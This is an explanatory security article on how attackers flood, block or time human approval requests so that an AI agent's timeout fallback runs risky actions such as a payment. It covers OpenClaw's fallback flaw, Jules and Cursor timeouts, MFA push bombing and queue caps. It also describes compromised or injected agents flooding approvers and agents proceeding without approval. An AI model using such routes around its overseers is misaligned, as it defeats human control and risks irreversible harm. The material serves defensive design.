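# Attacks that block or flood human approval channels to force an AI agent's default

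## How an AI agent asks for approval, and how an attacker can keep the answer from coming

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as reading messages and files, running commands, sending email and moving money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents stop and ask a person before taking them. An approval request is the message asking a person to allow one specific action before it runs, and the approver is the person or group entitled to answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of human approval.

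Products differ in when they ask for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) asks before every shell command and ChatGPT Actions asks before every call to an outside service, while some tools let the user grant permission for a whole session in advance.

Most writing on approval is about whether the person understands what they are allowing, but a missing answer is a different problem. Approvers sleep, travel and lose their phones, and software can't wait forever, so the system needs a rule for what to do when no one answers. An attacker who can prevent an answer, or count on none coming, gets whatever outcome that rule prescribes.

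### One payment, from proposal to answer

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices. The agent receives an $18,000 invoice from a supplier the company has never paid, and it proposes a transfer.

A rule now has to decide whether a person must approve. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a baseline in which reading data needs no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need a stricter check. The rule can also weigh circumstances such as the hour, the source of the request and recent anomalies. AWS wants fixed logic to make the final decision, not a language model that has read the same invoice, because text in the invoice could steer the model into rating the payment as low-risk, so that it would need only one reviewer.

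The transfer is to a stranger, so the rule requires the finance manager's approval, and the system pauses the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the whole call (the tool, the parameters and the risk assessment) as a snapshot, sends the request to the approver and suspends that chain of execution. If the manager approves, the software restores the snapshot, so the payment that runs is the one the agent proposed. Meanwhile, the agent gets an identifier for the pending request and can do other work, so one slow approver does not hold up everything. This also lets the agent raise more requests while the first is still open, though the paper is not concerned with that.

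A notification goes to the approver by email, through a message queue or in an approval app. The approval channel is everything between the agent and the approver's answer: the software, the network, the device, the notification and the approver's attention. A break anywhere in this channel looks the same from the agent's end.

The manager may or may not answer the request. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, lists the ways a suspended action can end: a person approves or rejects it, a timeout expires, or new information about policy or circumstances arrives. (If the manager approves the payment, Faramesh records the approval and reruns the original check with it as an additional fact, rather than releasing the payment directly.) The timeout is how long the system waits before it treats a request as permanently unanswered. The fallback, or default,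 is what the system does with the action when the timeout expires or when it can't reach an approver.

AWS counts a missing timeout as a design mistake, because the agent then stalls indefinitely whenever reviewers are away. When a request times out, AWS recommends escalating to a second reviewer or to management, or taking a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is looser. It lists sending money among the actions that must wait for explicit approval, but a few lines later its general rule for timeouts is to notify again, "proceed with safe default" or abort. It doesn't define a safe default for a payment. That choice may well fall to a developer who is thinking about managers who forget to check their phones, rather than about an attacker who wants them to miss the request.

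### Fail open and fail closed

A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when it cannot complete the check on it, and fails closed if it refuses the action. With a two-hour timeout that fails open, the $18,000 has left the account by the time the manager gets back. If the timeout fails closed, the supplier is still unpaid and may complain by email.

The distinction is much older than AI agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, and its Top Ten for 2025 has a category for the general problem, which MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, from the security-training company Secure Code Warrior, illustrates failing closed with a multi-step financial transaction: if an error occurs partway through, the system should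 roll back the whole transaction and start over. Without the rollback, an attacker who has broken into the transaction could drain the account, and trying to repair it midway can create mistakes that nobody can undo. An unanswered approval request fits the category a little awkwardly, because the software has not malfunctioned. The program did what its designers told it to do when the timer ran out, so an error log may well contain no record of it.

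### Blocking, flooding and off-hours timing

Blocking means stopping the request from reaching the approver or the answer from reaching the agent. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as an IT system that attackers can target like any other. It covers attacks that overload or crash the overseers' software. If the overseers are separate from the AI system, an attacker can also target their network, leaving them unable to intervene even if they know something is wrong. The paper lists monitoring and filtering network traffic as countermeasures to this threat. These help keep the connection working, but they don't determine what the AI system should do while the connection is down.

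In a flooding attack, the attacker causes so many requests or messages that the approver stops reading them or cannot get to the one that matters in time. (Security writers also use "flooding" for overloading a network with traffic, which counts as blocking here if it keeps the request from arriving.) An obvious defense is a pending cap, which limits how many approval requests can be open at once. Kodathala and colleagues audited agent runtimes, the software frameworks in which developers build agents, and found no cap or rate limit on pending requests in any runtime where they could measure this.

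In an off-hours attack, the attacker arranges for the request to go out when the approver is asleep, on leave or off duty. The notification reaches the approver's phone normally, but the approver doesn't see it, so the attacker doesn't need to break the channel or overload anyone.

### A tired yes and an unread request

Flooding can end in two ways, and discussions of "approval fatigue" tend to run them together.

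In one, the approver answers, but without checking each request carefully. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, has an example close to the payment case: planted instructions make an agent that processes expense claims escalate thousands of low-priority requests, and the reviewers approve the fraudulent ones along with the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the same decline without an attacker. A reviewer who gets five requests reads each of them with care, but one who has reached the three-hundredth routine request is primed to keep clicking, and the harmful action goes through. Those results come from modelling, not from observing people. Some evidence from users comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports about agents and users' files, which finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. Of those 105,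 80 involved automatic approval, as when users switch on a mode that allows every action to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind anticipates attacks built to induce it.

In the other case, the approver makes no mistake but never gets to the request. Say the finance manager spends one minute on each request and handles them in order of arrival. She can clear 120 in a two-hour window. If 150 are ahead of the $18,000 transfer, its timeout passes before she sees it, and the fallback applies.

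Tired approvals and unread requests need different remedies. Failing closed, which means refusing the action when no answer arrives, prevents the payment if the request goes unread. It doesn't help when a tired approver says yes, because the system has received an answer and never applies the fallback. Better explanations on the approval screen may help a tired approver, but not if nobody opens the request. A tired approval is also recorded under the approver's name, whereas an unread request leaves only a timeout, which an investigator may assume happened because the approver was busy.

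### Who the attacker may be

To get the $18,000 paid this way, an attacker needs a harmful action to be waiting for approval and nobody to answer before the timeout. Few attackers are in a position to fully control both.

An outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. In one of OWASP's scenarios, planted text makes a business assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, who trusts the assistant, sends the money. Here the outsider may put the instructions in an invoice they write. They can then influence what the agent proposes, and perhaps when and how often it asks for approval, but they have no control over the manager's phone. They therefore have to flood the manager with requests or time a request for when the manager is away.

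Someone who controls the network or the approver's device is in the opposite position. They can block the notification or the answer for as long as their access lasts, but they still need a payment worth letting through. They might wait for one or work with someone who can supply it. An attacker who controls the device may also be able to forge an approval, in which case they don't need to block the answer. Kodathala and colleagues exclude a compromised phone from the threats their defence is meant to handle. Ditz and colleagues name criminals seeking a ransom and foreign governments attacking critical infrastructure as possible attackers.

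An insider knows the duty roster, the length of the timeout and who stands in for whom, none of which requires technical access. The insider may even be the approver, and Ditz and colleagues list bribery and coercion of oversight staff as threats. Under a rule that fails open, a bribed approver only has to leave the request unanswered, which is harder to prove as misconduct than a signed approval.

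A compromised agent has more options than other attackers. In their threat model, Kodathala and colleagues assume that it chooses every action and writes every explanation, and that it can retry requests, flood the approval channel, open many sessions and act without being prompted by a person. OWASP has a separate entry, T13, for rogue agents that operate inside a larger system but outside normal monitoring. Whether a compromised agent also controls the timeout clock and the fallback depends on where they run. In the in-process frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues examined, the approval code runs inside the agent's own process, which makes it a weak check on that agent.

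### Why waiting longer does not settle it

When no reply comes, the agent cannot tell whether the manager has been blocked from answering or is in a long meeting. This is a well-known problem in distributed computing, where if there is no upper limit on how long a message may take, one process cannot tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. A timeout lets the agent stop waiting, but at the end of the two hours its only evidence about the cause is how long the silence has lasted.

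Silence alone is usually weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the manager answers 90% of requests within two hours on a working Tuesday but only 10% on a Saturday night, and that in one case out of a thousand an attacker blocks her answer completely. On Tuesday, two hours of silence raise the probability of blocking from 0.1% to about 1%. On Saturday, it stays at about 0.1%. An agent that treated every silence as an attack would therefore be wrong about 99 times in 100 even during office hours, and silence is the weakest evidence at the times an attacker would choose. A longer timeout gives a manager who is running late more time to answer. It also makes blocking harder, since the attacker has to keep it up for longer, but any finite timeout eventually runs out.

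An agent needs evidence beyond the wait itself to tell why no answer has come. A delivery receipt shows that a message reached the phone, but not that a person saw it. With a supervised channel, the system tests the channel continually, so it detects a loss and treats it as an event in itself. Supervision can expose blocking, but not flooding or off-hours timing, because the channel still works in those cases.

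### How OWASP and others describe the threat

OWASP lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as threat T10 in version 1.1 of its guide, dated December 2025. The entry covers attacks that exploit the limits of human attention or compromise the interface through which people oversee agents. One of its three scenarios ends in rushed approvals. In the other two, the attacker obscures information that reviewers need or wears down their trust in the system. An example with home security cameras comes closer to a request going unread. In it, attackers manipulate the inputs of an alert system until reviewers have trouble finding the real threats, but no timeout is involved. OWASP's proposed defences include ranking the review queue by risk, automating low-risk approvals, limiting how often agents may notify people and spreading the work across reviewers. These all address the volume of requests, so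 a system could adopt every one and still pay a supplier when an approval request times out.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) catalogue the abuse of approval timeouts in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, published in March 2026, as "Time-Based Default Exploit for Critical Decisions". The attacker finds an approval timeout that permits automatic execution and submits a high-risk request during a gap in coverage. In their example, a request made on a Friday with a two-hour timeout executes before anyone reviews it on Monday. In the payment case, the agent would ask at six on Friday evening and pay at eight, and the manager would read the request on Monday. They also mention organisations spread across time zones, and floods of requests that overwhelm reviewers. They add that several cooperating agents make the problem worse when they route requests to different reviewers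 and each reviewer assumes that another will catch the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend countering this with timeouts proportional to the risk, more than one approver, detection of suspiciously timed requests, escalation instead of automatic execution, and rejection by default. These defenses are not equally strong. A second approver guards against one person wrongly saying yes, but doesn't help if neither approver responds and the system pays on timeout.

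Both documents describe threats, and neither entry reports an observed incident. OWASP presents the camera system as hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues gave a generative AI model a long technical description of multi-agent systems and had it reason about possible attacks, which yielded about 1,700 candidate threats. A certified specialist then reviewed these for plausibility, and the published catalogue has 193 main items. The team was still searching the literature for each threat when it published. This process can identify coherent attacks, but it can't establish whether anyone has tried them or how often they would work. The Friday example also assumes an agent that fails open, the reverse of what AWS recommends, so its importance depends on how deployed agents handle unanswered requests.

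## OpenClaw's approval timeout and what other agents do when nobody answers

The Friday payment that Nguyen and colleagues describe goes through only if the agent proceeds when a timeout expires. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, has a setting that can make it do this. In April 2026 its developers fixed a flaw in which a timeout could override a stricter rule. The documented defaults also changed more than once that year, and for a while owners could not easily tell from the manual what the agent would do with an unanswered request.

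### Three settings for running commands

An OpenClaw agent can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage. Its owner can also let it run commands on a host, which is either the computer running OpenClaw's main process (the gateway) or another computer linked to the gateway (a node). OpenClaw's manual page *Exec approvals* gives three settings for commands run on the host.

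| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `security` | Which commands may run | `deny`: none; `allowlist`: those on the owner's list; `full`: all |
| `ask` | When a person has to approve | `off`: never; `on-miss`: when the command is not on the list; `always`: every time |
| `askFallback` | What happens when a command needs approval but no approval interface is reachable | `deny`: refuse it; `allowlist`: run it if it is on the list; `full`: run it |

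The settings exist in two places, a general configuration and a file on the host. Where the two differ, OpenClaw applies the stricter one.

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a host set to `allowlist` and `on-miss`. A program that reads PDF files is on the owner's list, so the agent can use it without asking. The program that submits payments is not, so OpenClaw sends an approval request to the connected approval clients, which may include a Mac app, a web control panel or a chat service such as Slack. The owner can allow the command once, deny it, or allow it always. Choosing "always" normally adds the program to the list, and under `on-miss` the agent can then use it without asking.

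An approval covers only the command that the owner saw, as with the saved snapshot in the payment example. On a node, the gateway rejects the run if the command, the working folder or the session has changed since the request. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file, and refuses to run it if someone has edited it since. OpenClaw's developers call this file check best-effort. They clearly thought about what an approval should permit, but took longer to decide what to allow when nobody answers.

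OpenClaw fails closed when `askFallback` is `deny` and fails open when it is `full`. The effect of `allowlist` depends on the `ask` setting. Under `on-miss`, OpenClaw usually asks because a command is not on the list, so `allowlist` will refuse nearly all the same commands as `deny`. Under `always`, OpenClaw also asks about listed commands, and those will run without approval when nobody is reachable, which an owner who chose `always` to be careful may not expect.

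### No approval client, or no answer in time

The April 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* distinguishes between an approver who can't be reached and one who doesn't reply. If no approval client can accept the request, perhaps because the Mac app is closed and the owner hasn't set up a chat client, OpenClaw applies the `askFallback` setting. If a client accepts the request but nobody decides before the timeout (30 minutes by default), OpenClaw reports a denial to the agent.

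This distinction determines which attacks work against an owner who has set the fallback to `full`. According to the April description, an attacker who disconnects every approval client gets the command through without waiting out the 30 minutes. If the attacker instead sends the request while the owner is asleep, it is denied because the owner's phone received it.

However, the software did not keep the two cases separate. In a July 2026 redesign plan, OpenClaw's developers list a gap in the existing system: a timeout "can still become allow through askFallback". An owner who had read in April that an expired request counts as a denial could therefore have had an agent that ran the command anyway. In that case the sleeping owner was exposed too, though an attacker had to wait half an hour for the request to expire. The same plan shows that requests from plugins (add-ons that give the agent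 more tools) have a separate timeout setting, so one installation can handle unanswered requests in two different ways.

### CVE-2026-42423

An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so an owner who puts one on the allowlist has in effect allowed anything the agent can write. OpenClaw's optional `strictInlineEval` setting requires explicit approval for commands that contain their code inline instead of pointing to a file, even if the interpreter is on the list. Choosing "always allow" for such a command does not add it to the list.

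In the affected versions, the approval request for one of these commands could time out, and the fallback could then let the command run. The flaw became public on 8 April 2026 and is listed as CVE-2026-42423 in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.8* (2026), the official record from the security company that assigned the number, lists all versions before 2026.4.8 as affected and that version as the fix. It classifies the flaw as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely (Failing Open)", and credits zsx and KeenSecurityLab with finding and reporting it.

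VulnCheck scores the vulnerability 7.7 out of 10 on the current version of the standard severity scale and 7.5 on the previous one, both in the "high" band. VulnCheck assumes that the attacker already has some access, that conditions are favourable, and that the user doesn't need to take any action. The last assumption fits this attack, which works only if the user does nothing.

Other databases describe the flaw differently, and an owner who relied on one of them could be misled. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33674 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces the project's own advisory, which lists versions up to 2026.4.2 as affected. OSV, which software tools use to find vulnerable packages, also includes 2026.4.5 and 2026.4.7 in *CVE-2026-42423* (2026), so the two disagree about whether an owner running 2026.4.7 is vulnerable. GitLab's *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026) gives the wider range but scores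 the flaw at only 6.2 and classifies it as improper input validation, so someone searching GitLab's database for systems that fail open would miss it.

The advisory describes OpenClaw as a local assistant under its user's control and does not assume a service that several customers share. Similarly, OpenClaw's developers say in the manual that approvals are meant to reduce accidental execution, not to separate users from one another. Anyone who has logged in to the gateway already counts as a trusted operator. The score therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of what a stranger on the internet could do to an OpenClaw owner. A likelier danger, which the advisory doesn't discuss, is that an agent reads planted instructions and proposes a command its owner would have refused.

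The case shows that a shipped agent had this weakness, but there is no sign that anyone used it in an attack. At the end of April, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate it, although a successful attack would give full control. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42423* (2026) still listed that assessment in mid-November, along with an estimated chance of exploitation of about 0.3%.

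### Two reasonable rules that disagree about silence

The fallback keeps an agent useful while its owner is away, and the strict setting requires explicit approval for commands that can't be judged by checking the program's name against a list. When the owner answers, that answer decides under both rules whether the command runs. The rules conflict only when nobody answers, because the fallback then supplies a decision without the approval that the strict setting requires. In the affected versions, the fallback could override the strict setting.

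The company with the $18,000 invoice could make the same mistake. One policy might require the finance manager's approval for every payment to a new supplier, while another, written for busy weeks, releases any payment under $20,000 that has waited two hours. If both cover the invoice and the software applies the second policy last, it will pay the invoice after two hours without the manager's approval. Whoever wrote the first policy may never learn that the second one exists.

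OpenClaw already had a principle that points to the right answer: the stricter of two configurations wins. As documented, that principle compares the general configuration with the file on the host, but doesn't compare the rule that requires approval with the rule for what to do when no approval arrives. The fallback is easy to overlook because it looks like error handling, but when set to `full` it permits any request still waiting for approval.

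Ordinary testing would probably miss such a conflict, because a developer who clicks "allow" and then "deny" under the strict setting gets the correct result both times. A test that would catch it turns on each rule that requires approval, tries it with each fallback value, and lets the request expire. According to the advisory that Positive Technologies reproduces, OpenClaw's developers ran regression tests on this boundary before publishing the fix.

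### How the documented defaults changed during 2026

OpenClaw's manual of 20 January 2026 gave `deny` as the default fallback when the approval app was unavailable, and still did in March. By 17 April, nine days after the flaw became public, the manual gave a new default for commands on the host, with `security` set to `full`, `ask` to `off` and `askFallback` to `full`. OpenClaw calls this combination "YOLO" mode, and its developers described it as what an owner gets unless they tighten it. In this mode, an attacker doesn't need to stop anyone from answering, because the agent doesn't ask for approval.

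The April manual also gave contradictory defaults for the fallback. The section on YOLO mode listed `full`, while the introduction to the same page still listed `deny`. In May OpenClaw repeated both statements. The contradiction mattered most to owners who wanted to approve commands. The manual's advice for them was to go back to `allowlist` and `on-miss`, or to `deny`, but it didn't mention the fallback. An owner who followed this advice would have seen the same approval prompts whichever default was correct, but when no approval client was reachable, the agent would have run the command if the default was `full` and refused it if the default was `deny`.

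The June edition settled what happens when nobody can receive a request. If the owner leaves `askFallback` out of the file, OpenClaw uses `deny`, and an owner who wants the agent to proceed has to write `full`. The June page also drops the sentence that made YOLO the default, but it gives no new default for `security` or `ask`, so it doesn't establish whether a fresh installation sends requests at all. The `deny` default applies only when the entry is missing, so owners who wrote `full` into the file in the spring, or used the shortcut that writes it, presumably still have it.

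By then, OpenClaw had added a single `mode` setting that combines the older ones. Its `auto` value sends a command that is not on the list to an automatic reviewer before any person is asked. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends `auto` for coding agents so that owners don't get a prompt for every unlisted command. Fewer prompts may leave people more attention for the rest, but the automatic reviewer then decides some cases that a person used to decide.

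In the current manual, the strict setting overrides the mode without prompts. To skip ordinary approval prompts, OpenClaw now requires `full` mode, matching settings on the host and `strictInlineEval` turned off. An owner can still give up explicit approval for inline code, but only deliberately. Some sessions with full permission can skip the host's approval check, again with exceptions for strict inline code. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* reports that by September, choosing `full` also required administrator rights, and that Claude Code, Codex and Goose, like OpenClaw, enforce approvals in program code. A language model therefore cannot get past the check by arguing, but the code will still carry out a bad fallback.

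### Agents that go ahead without a reply

Google's coding agent Jules approves its own plans if the user doesn't. Jules copies the user's code into a virtual machine, then presents a plan with a button to approve it before any coding starts. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if users navigate away, Jules will eventually approve the plan on a timer, so there is "no need to babysit". Google doesn't state how long the timer runs.

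This fallback fails open by design, as its maker says. One missed reply approves every step in the plan, not just a single command. The stakes are lower than with a payment, because the work starts in a virtual machine and the user can throw away bad code. Still, an attacker who had planted instructions in the project's files would not have to keep the user from replying, because Google has already told the user that they can leave.

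Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent for plans that no person reviews. The agent critiques and refines these plans before Jules runs any code, and Google reported a 9.5% reduction in task failures. That figure measures the quality of ordinary work, and Google gives none for plans that an attacker has influenced. AWS's objection that planted text can steer a model also applies to the critic.

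Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a timer whose effect depends on what the agent asked. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from threads on Cursor's user forum, not its manual. The agent needs the user's approval to switch between planning a change and carrying it out. A reply in the thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough* gives the timeout as 15 seconds. If it expires while the user is in another window, Cursor reports to the agent that the user rejected the switch. System notifications can alert the user but don't extend the timeout.

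When the agent has asked to enter planning mode, this "rejection" can lead it to skip the plan and start on the work, which is the complaint in the thread's title. In *Switch Timer is useless*, another user reports the opposite problem. The agent doesn't start after the user has told it to go ahead, because the switch out of planning mode expires. Cursor treats silence as a no in both cases, which removes a safeguard in the first and holds up work in the second. A developer who sets every timeout to "deny" therefore still has to check what the agent is free to do after the denial.

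### Agents that refuse or keep waiting

Cloudflare and Anthropic both document ways to deny actions that nobody has approved. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, recommends a timeout so that work doesn't wait indefinitely, followed by escalation or automatic rejection. Its example uses seven days, so the Friday-evening payment could wait for an answer well past Monday morning. Anthropic's kit for building agents includes a mode called `dontAsk`, which denies anything the developer hasn't allowed in advance. The software never calls the function that would ask a person, so an attacker has no approval request to block or delay, but the developer has to foresee every permission the agent will need.

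Other agents usually wait indefinitely for an answer. The broadest comparison is Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (November 2026). A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tools, asks for permission and stores the conversation. Joshi builds one called Crewroom and tested ten others by hand. The tests showed how five of them handle an unanswered approval request, and four of those wait without a limit.

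This is weak evidence for how agents in general behave. Joshi doesn't name the products compared, didn't record their versions or the test dates, and describes the findings as recollection rather than a record others can check. The findings do suggest that some developers deliberately make their agents wait for an answer, although AWS considers this a design mistake.

Joshi's rule for Crewroom is that the program never answers an approval request automatically while it is running. He counts denying a request after a timeout as answering on the person's behalf, and suggests sending a reminder after a delay instead. Waiting indefinitely leaves an attacker no deadline to run out, though the task may stall. But if a request is still open when the program restarts, Joshi writes, the closing process answers "cancel", and the agent treats this as a refusal by the user. He leaves open whether requests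 should survive a restart. A developer who chooses to wait forever still needs a fallback for when the program stops.

Joshi proposes that when work starts with nobody present, such as a scheduled task at night, the harness should immediately refuse any action that would need approval. The harness decides whether someone is present from the message that started the work, not from the conversation as a whole. Otherwise, an owner who typed one message in the morning would still count as present at 3 a.m. Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by triggering a scheduled task while the owner sleeps. The rule doesn't cover work that a person starts and then walks away from, because the harness still treats it as attended. Joshi says the rule is based on reasoning and has not been fully tested.

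He also wants every refusal message to include its source (a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask) and confirm that the action did not happen. An agent that receives only "denied" may try again or look for a workaround. In Cursor's case, the agent would learn that the user never replied, instead of receiving a decision the user didn't make. An investigator could also use the record to distinguish a refusal from a lack of reply.

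Joshi's catalogue includes a rule that a notification on a locked phone can offer a button to deny a request, but not one to approve it. He lists it as an option that makes approvals safer but slower. If the finance manager left her locked phone in a taxi, whoever found it could refuse the $18,000 transfer but could not approve it. The rule protects the payment only if the agent also fails closed or keeps waiting. If the timeout fails open, a thief can ignore the request and the payment will still go through. Whoever has the phone can also deny requests that the manager would have approved.

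## Flooding approvers, from login prompts to AI agents

An attacker can flood an approver's phone with requests without having access to the phone. Attackers did this with login prompts before there were AI agents to target, and some of the defences companies adopted then also apply to AI agents.

### Login prompts and the Uber intrusion

Many companies protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password. In a common version, the login system notifies the account owner's phone once someone enters the right password, and the owner presses a button to allow the login. An attacker who has the password can trigger that notification as often as they like. Security staff call it push bombing, or MFA fatigue, when the attacker keeps doing this until the owner accepts. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) warns that an attacker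 can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time. Some owners accept by accident or to stop the notifications, and others assume that one of the requests must be genuine.

An attacker used push bombing to break into the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests blocked access at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

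From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions for a number of tools, including Slack. The attacker posted a message to the whole company, downloaded some internal Slack messages, and accessed or downloaded information from a tool the finance team uses to manage some invoices. When Uber published this account within days, it was still investigating and had seen no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps or the databases with customers' payment details. The account doesn't give the number of requests or how long they went on, so the case doesn't show how large a flood has to be.

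A login prompt fails closed, meaning that nobody gets in if the account owner refuses or ignores it. The attacker therefore needed the contractor to approve a request, though one approval was enough, however many requests the contractor had already refused. An agent that fails open is easier to attack because it proceeds when nobody answers, so a flood only has to keep the approver busy until the request times out.

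### What number matching changed

A month after the Uber intrusion, CISA recommended number matching to organisations that use push notifications and can't yet move to a stronger method. The login screen displays a number, and the account owner must type it into the phone app to approve the login. During push bombing, only the attacker sees the login screen, so even an owner who wants to give in doesn't know what to type. Every attempt produces a new number, so sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker.

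In a companion fact sheet, CISA rates push notifications with number matching as resistant to push bombing but vulnerable to phishing. An attacker could call the owner, pose as the IT department and read out the number. CISA describes number matching as an interim measure and prefers login methods that also resist phishing.

CISA also advises companies to investigate prompts that users deny. The system sends a prompt only after someone has entered the correct password, so a denial may mean that a stranger has it. A denied prompt is therefore much better evidence of an attack than an unanswered one.

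Number matching only partly carries over to AI agents. At a login, it shows that the person approving can see the screen where the request began, which distinguishes the owner from an attacker. An AI agent's request comes from the owner's own agent, so the owner can see the right number even when text planted in an invoice prompted the request. Typing a number may still interrupt a reflexive approval, but it doesn't help when nobody reads the request.

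### Email bombing

Email bombing hides an important message among many others. For instance, an attacker who has broken into a victim's shopping account enters the victim's email address into hundreds of newsletter sign-up forms, then places an order. The shop's confirmation arrives among hundreds of other emails, and the victim may not find it until the goods have shipped.

The victim could have cancelled the order after reading the confirmation email. The email in effect opens a veto window, a waiting period after which an action proceeds unless someone objects. The attacker profits if the victim stays silent, so they don't need to deceive the victim about the order or persuade them to press anything.

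Each newsletter may come from a legitimate company that has sent only one or two messages, so a limit on messages per sender would stop very few of them. An effective limit has to count everything that reaches the inbox. Per-sender limits have the same problem when several agents send requests to one approver.

### How 20 requests can use up an hour

Suppose the finance manager spends three minutes on each request, because she looks up the supplier and checks the account number. She handles requests in order of arrival, and each one times out after 60 minutes. An attacker gets 20 filler requests into her queue just ahead of the $18,000 transfer. The fillers take her 20 × 3 = 60 minutes, so the transfer request times out as she finishes the last of them.

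The attacker generally needs about as many filler requests as the approver can handle within one timeout. Doubling the timeout to two hours raises that number from 20 to 40. This hurts the company more than the attacker, because software can produce the extra 20 requests in moments, while the manager loses another hour.

Once the timeout expires, the fallback decides the payment, even if she has answered all 20 fillers correctly.

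Three minutes is an assumption, and people in experiments decide much faster. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. The median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt, which briefly describes the action, and 39 seconds with a prompt that gave the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done so far. At those speeds, an approver could clear about 220 requests an hour with the conventional prompt or 93 with the detailed one, and an attacker would need that many filler requests to occupy the approver for an hour.

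Volunteers decided faster with the conventional prompt but were also easier to fool, approving 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% with the log. An approval screen that helps people judge requests can therefore make it easier for an attacker to delay them, because they spend longer on each one. The volunteers had everything they needed on the screen, but a manager approving a payment might have to phone the supplier, so three minutes may be about right.

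The calculation also depends on the order in which she reviews requests. If her software ranks them by risk, as OWASP proposes, a large transfer to a stranger moves ahead of 20 trivial file changes. The attacker then needs filler requests that also look risky, such as other payments. These are harder to produce but take the manager longer to check.

### What agent runtimes allow

In an audit published in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure flooding in seven agent runtimes and found that none of them limits such a queue. In five of the seven, a single response from the language model opened 20 requests, which would fill the finance manager's hour.

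The audit covers the runtimes as supplied. Developers who build on them can add a limit, and some presumably have. But those who rely on the built-in pause may not realise they need one, because the pause works when they test it with one request.

### Caps for each agent and each approver

The simplest remedy is to cap each agent's pending requests. With a cap of five, one compromised agent can occupy the manager for 15 minutes, and she still reaches the transfer with plenty of time left.

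Suppose the company runs several agents and the attacker controls four of them. Each opens five filler requests, as the cap permits, and the invoice agent's transfer joins the queue behind all 20. The manager has the same problem as before, although no agent has broken the rule. As with the newsletters, the cap limits how much each sender can send but not the total that the recipient has to handle.

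The cap therefore also has to apply to each approver. If the manager can have only five open requests across all agents, any request that enters her queue has at most four ahead of it, and she starts on it within 12 minutes. The per-agent cap is still useful because without it one agent could take all five places.

The designer must also decide what happens to a sixth request when the queue is full. If the software treats a full queue as an approver who can't be reached, and the fallback is to proceed, the cap makes the attack easier, because five fillers are enough to release the payment instead of 20. If the sixth request waits outside the queue with its 60-minute clock running, the attacker can still run out the timeout. The designer can avoid this by starting the clock only when the request reaches the approver, or by refusing the request. Either choice still lets an attacker hold up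 legitimate work.

A pending cap also doesn't limit the total number of requests. As soon as the manager answers one filler request, the agent can raise another, so her queue never empties even though it never holds more than five. At three minutes each, she would review 160 in an eight-hour day. A rate limit, which restricts how many requests an agent may raise in a given period, is meant to prevent this.

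The limit has to match how fast the person can review requests. Kodathala and colleagues built a defence that allows each session six calls a minute and one open request, and each user three open requests. Our manager needs three minutes to review one request, and a session could make 18 calls in that time. For her, the caps on open requests would provide nearly all the protection.

They tested such limits against a simulated approver, a program that overlooks suspicious details with a set probability. Floods succeeded in every trial without limits and in 45 to 60% of trials with them. Success meant obtaining an approval, so these figures count mistaken approvals, not requests that timed out. Limits reduced the number of requests an attacker could send, but the approver could still overlook suspicious details in each one that remained. The simulated flood ran within one session, so it didn't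 test the per-user cap, which is the limit that matters when an attacker controls four agents.

### When more requests can mean less safety

Caps keep the queue short enough for the approver to reach each request. They don't ensure that she is still paying attention when she gets there. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, models how her attention might decline. It describes an agent with a guard, a piece of software that scores each action for risk and either allows it or escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is

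r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until l exceeds C. Each further request lowers r by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, r reaches that minimum at the 65th request.

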